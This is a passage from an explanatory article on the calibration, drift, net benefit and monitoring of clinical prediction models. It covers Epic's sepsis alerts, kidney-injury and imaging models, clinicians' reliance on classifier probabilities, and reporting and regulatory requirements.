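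In these counts, sepsis occurred in 12% of the flagged stays and 5.4% of the others. Under Hoessly's two conditions, the alerts were therefore better than no alerts only for a hospital with a threshold below 12%, which means accepting more than seven false alerts for each true one. They were better than treating every patient as a possible sepsis case only if the threshold was above 5.4%. This range overstates the alerts' usefulness, because doctors had already started antibiotics in time for most of the flagged patients with sepsis. Only 183 of the flagged patients had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 alerts.

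The dispute over Epic's sepsis model is partly about how sepsis is labeled. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis is correct under the company's definition of sepsis, which relies on billing codes, but considers that definition imprecise. Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

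Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022 and reports that 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems. For each system, they found the score at which alerts would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

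| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Sepsis among flagged patients | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version was clearly better than the old one at distinguishing cases from non-cases, but the same alert threshold gave different results at each site. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Each health system still needed to choose its own threshold, even though it had already fine-tuned the model on its own past patients.

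A clinician who read the scores as percentages would also overestimate the risk of sepsis. Every flagged patient at Emory had scored at least 37, but only 25% had sepsis. This is not a full calibration test, because the model updates the score every 15 minutes and flags a patient who reaches the threshold even once. But when Wong and colleagues counted every score separately, only 14% of the scores above Emory's threshold were followed by sepsis later in the stay. The rates at the other three sites were also below the threshold score, though only slightly at Michigan.

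### Drift over time

*Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017) followed seven models that predict sudden kidney damage in hospital patients. The models were developed on admissions to US veterans' hospitals from 2003 and tested on each of the next nine years. Discrimination remained stable, with AUCs of roughly 0.75, but all the models came to overestimate risk. The overestimate grew for the regression models and stayed small for the random forest and the neural network.

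*Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) found a similar pattern for models that predict death within 30 days of admission. One kind of penalised logistic regression drifted about as little as the random forest, so low drift was not exclusive to more complex models. A 2026 review, *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, suggests that simple models and local recalibration matter more than architecture when moving a model to a new hospital.

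Drift doesn't always change many decisions. Van Calster and colleagues report that the rate of kidney damage in the veterans' hospitals fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. If nothing else had changed, a predicted risk of 10% would then correspond to a true risk of 8.1%, by the prevalence formula. A hospital with a threshold of 10% would wrongly flag patients with predictions between 10% and 12.3%. Wrongly flagging 100 such patients would be equivalent to losing at most about two true positives.

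This may explain why *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) found that calibration shifted for models of delirium and sepsis without affecting their clinical utility. EuroSCORE drifted much further. By the end, its average prediction was 7.6% while actual mortality was 2.8%, so any decision threshold between the two would have put the average patient on the wrong side.

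### Recent evidence from imaging

Imaging studies from 2026 often report both calibration and net benefit, but many are small. *MRI-derived deep-feature model for differentiating stage I endometrial carcinoma* compared four models for telling early cancer of the womb lining from a precancerous overgrowth. Their calibration slopes were close to 1 on the training patients, 0.67 to 0.91 on other patients from the same centre, and 0.13 to 0.84 at a second centre. With a slope of 0.13 and an intercept of 0, a predicted risk of 90% would mean a true risk of 57%, and a predicted risk of 10% would mean a true risk of 43%, so a doctor who reassured patients with a 10% prediction would miss many cancers.

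The model with the highest net benefit also differed between the two centres. At the first, it was generally the one that combined clinical data with standard image measurements. At the second, a model based on neural-network features did better at thresholds between about 0.15 and 0.80. If the second centre had relied on the first centre's results, it would have chosen the worse model for decisions in that range.

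*Multiparametric MRI radiomics and clinical features for preoperative prediction of high-grade meningioma* tested six models on 57 patients at a second hospital, 9 of whom (15.8%) had a high-grade tumour of the brain's lining. The clinical data caused the miscalibration. The model that used only these data predicted an average risk of 49.7%, and its calibration intercept of −1.665 means that its predicted odds were about five times too high. If they were too high by that factor for every patient, clinicians using a 30% treatment threshold would wrongly treat everyone with a prediction between 30% and 69%. The four models that used only images showed no clear overall bias. With only nine high-grade cases, however, the clinical model's odds could be anywhere from about 2.6 to 11 times too high, and the image models could have sizeable errors that the test was too small to detect.

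Two other studies found that a model can remain useful despite poor calibration. *Automatic early detection of pathological signs following primary total hip arthroplasty* describes a model for hip X-rays that overestimated risk on outside patients, which may have added false positives. It still did better than treating everyone or treating no one across a range of thresholds. In *Segmentation-Guided Hybrid Deep Learning for Pulmonary Nodule Detection and Risk Prediction*, a lung-nodule model had a high ECE of 0.209 but a higher net benefit than treating everyone or treating no one. Its calibrated version also did better than the uncalibrated one, mostly at thresholds from 0.10 to 0.40, where doctors decide on follow-up scans and biopsies. Mishra and colleagues' argument implies that the hip model might also benefit from recalibration.

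### Clearing normal scans and referring doubtful ones

A hospital might let a classifier clear normal scans without a radiologist. Missing a disease is much worse than reading a normal scan, so the predicted probability of disease at which a radiologist reads the scan has to be very low. If that threshold is 0.5%, the hospital is willing to have a radiologist read 199 normal scans to find one abnormal scan.

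Suppose the classifier clears 6,000 of 10,000 chest X-rays and predicts an average disease probability of 0.2% for them. If that prediction is right, 12 patients with disease go home undetected. If the true rate is 1%, 60 do, and the hospital would have done better to have radiologists read all the cleared scans. This error of 0.8 percentage points adds only 0.005 to the ECE and would be too small to see on an ordinary reliability diagram.

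Miscalibration among cleared scans is also hard to rule out. Even if radiologists reread 600 of them and found no disease, the true disease rate could be as high as 0.5%. The hospital should therefore test the cleared group separately, with a sample large enough to exclude any rate it considers too high.

Referral of doubtful cases can fail even when the number of referrals rises. In the earlier example of 1,000 chest X-rays, suppose a radiologist checks every prediction with a confidence below 0.9. On clean images, the radiologist checks 400 X-rays, and the 600 unchecked predictions include 30 errors. On noisy images, the radiologist checks 600, and the 400 unchecked predictions include 100 errors. The department would see the extra referrals and might conclude that the safeguard was working, although it was missing more than three times as many errors.

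Calibration matters less when a clinic can see only a fixed number of patients, because the clinic only needs to rank them by risk. Binuya and colleagues report advice to prioritize discrimination when resources are limited and the aim is to target high-risk patients.

### Showing the probability to a clinician

With most medical classifiers, a clinician sees the predicted probability and makes the final decision. The clinician might ignore a probability that looks wrong, or might trust a wrong one over a correct first impression. Experiments have found that showing clinicians a classifier's output can improve or worsen their decisions.

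Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, asked clinicians to diagnose pictures of skin lesions before and after seeing a classifier's probability for each diagnosis. The clinicians' accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%, and the least experienced gained the most. But when the researchers made the classifier favour a wrong diagnosis, it misled clinicians at every level of experience.

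In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure. Without help, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, while predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding pictures showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the biased model helped little, leaving accuracy 9.1 points below the starting level.

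Both experiments changed the diagnosis the model favoured, so they don't isolate the effect of miscalibration. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance, and Decision Efficacy* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) came closer to isolating it. Participants who saw miscalibrated confidence relied on the system less appropriately, made worse decisions and found the miscalibration hard to detect. When told about it, they trusted the system less but ignored too much good advice, and their decisions didn't improve. The participants were not clinicians, who may know enough about a case to catch some of these errors. Still, a warning label on a poorly calibrated classifier is probably a weak substitute for recalibration.

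Patients also act on probabilities, often without any fixed threshold. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a model that overestimates the chance of a live birth after in vitro fertilisation. It gives couples false hope even if the treatment they are offered doesn't change, and net benefit doesn't count this harm. When clinicians pass probabilities on to patients, calibration matters across the whole range of predicted probabilities.

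### Monitoring a classifier in use

Hoessly's first condition gives hospitals a simple check for monitoring. If a clinic's threshold is 20%, at least 20% of the patients it flags should turn out to have the disease. When the true rate is 10%, 200 flagged patients are enough to show the problem, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 14%. When it is 18%, the clinic needs about 1,400. Errors that are harder to detect also do less harm. On average, each unnecessary treatment decision does a fifth as much harm at a true rate of 18% as at 10%.

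The check can miss a problem among patients just above the threshold, as in the example of the two flagged groups with true risks of 50% and 10%, so the clinic should also check the disease rate in a narrow band on either side of the threshold. It may need to follow up a random sample of patients below the threshold, because their diagnoses often go unconfirmed.

Alerts can also affect the labels used to evaluate them. Wong and colleagues identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures. An alert could prompt a doctor to order both, and if the patient then counted as a sepsis case, the model would look more accurate. The recorded rate of sepsis didn't rise after the new version came into use, which is somewhat reassuring. But the older version had already been sending alerts, so the comparison can't show what the rate would have been without alerts.

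*Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* recommends updating models in response to rapid drift rather than only once or twice a year. A new scanner, a new treatment or a change in referral rules is a good reason to check calibration immediately.

### What reporting guidelines and regulators ask

Under TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline for papers on clinical prediction models, researchers should explain how they measured performance, for example discrimination, calibration and clinical utility. They should also report confidence intervals and describe any recalibration. The guideline is a reporting checklist and sets no minimum standard for performance, so a paper on a badly calibrated model can comply by reporting the result honestly.

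The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy from high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. Providers must state the accuracy and how they measured it in the instructions for use, and collect performance data once the system is on the market. They must also design for human oversight, including awareness of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The Act's article on accuracy doesn't mention calibration, so unless a technical standard or another law requires it, a provider could report accuracy and AUC without showing whether about 10% of patients given a 10% risk have the predicted outcome. The duties for high-risk systems take effect later than other parts of the Act.

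In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. The guidance, which is not legally binding, recommends that manufacturers report the uncertainty of their performance estimates and plan how to monitor devices in use. Manufacturers can also ask the agency to authorise specified changes in advance, under a predetermined change control plan. Such a plan could allow a manufacturer to recalibrate a device's probabilities without a new application each time. It would need to specify which data the manufacturer will use, how it will test the recalibrated probabilities and when it will withdraw a correction that fails.
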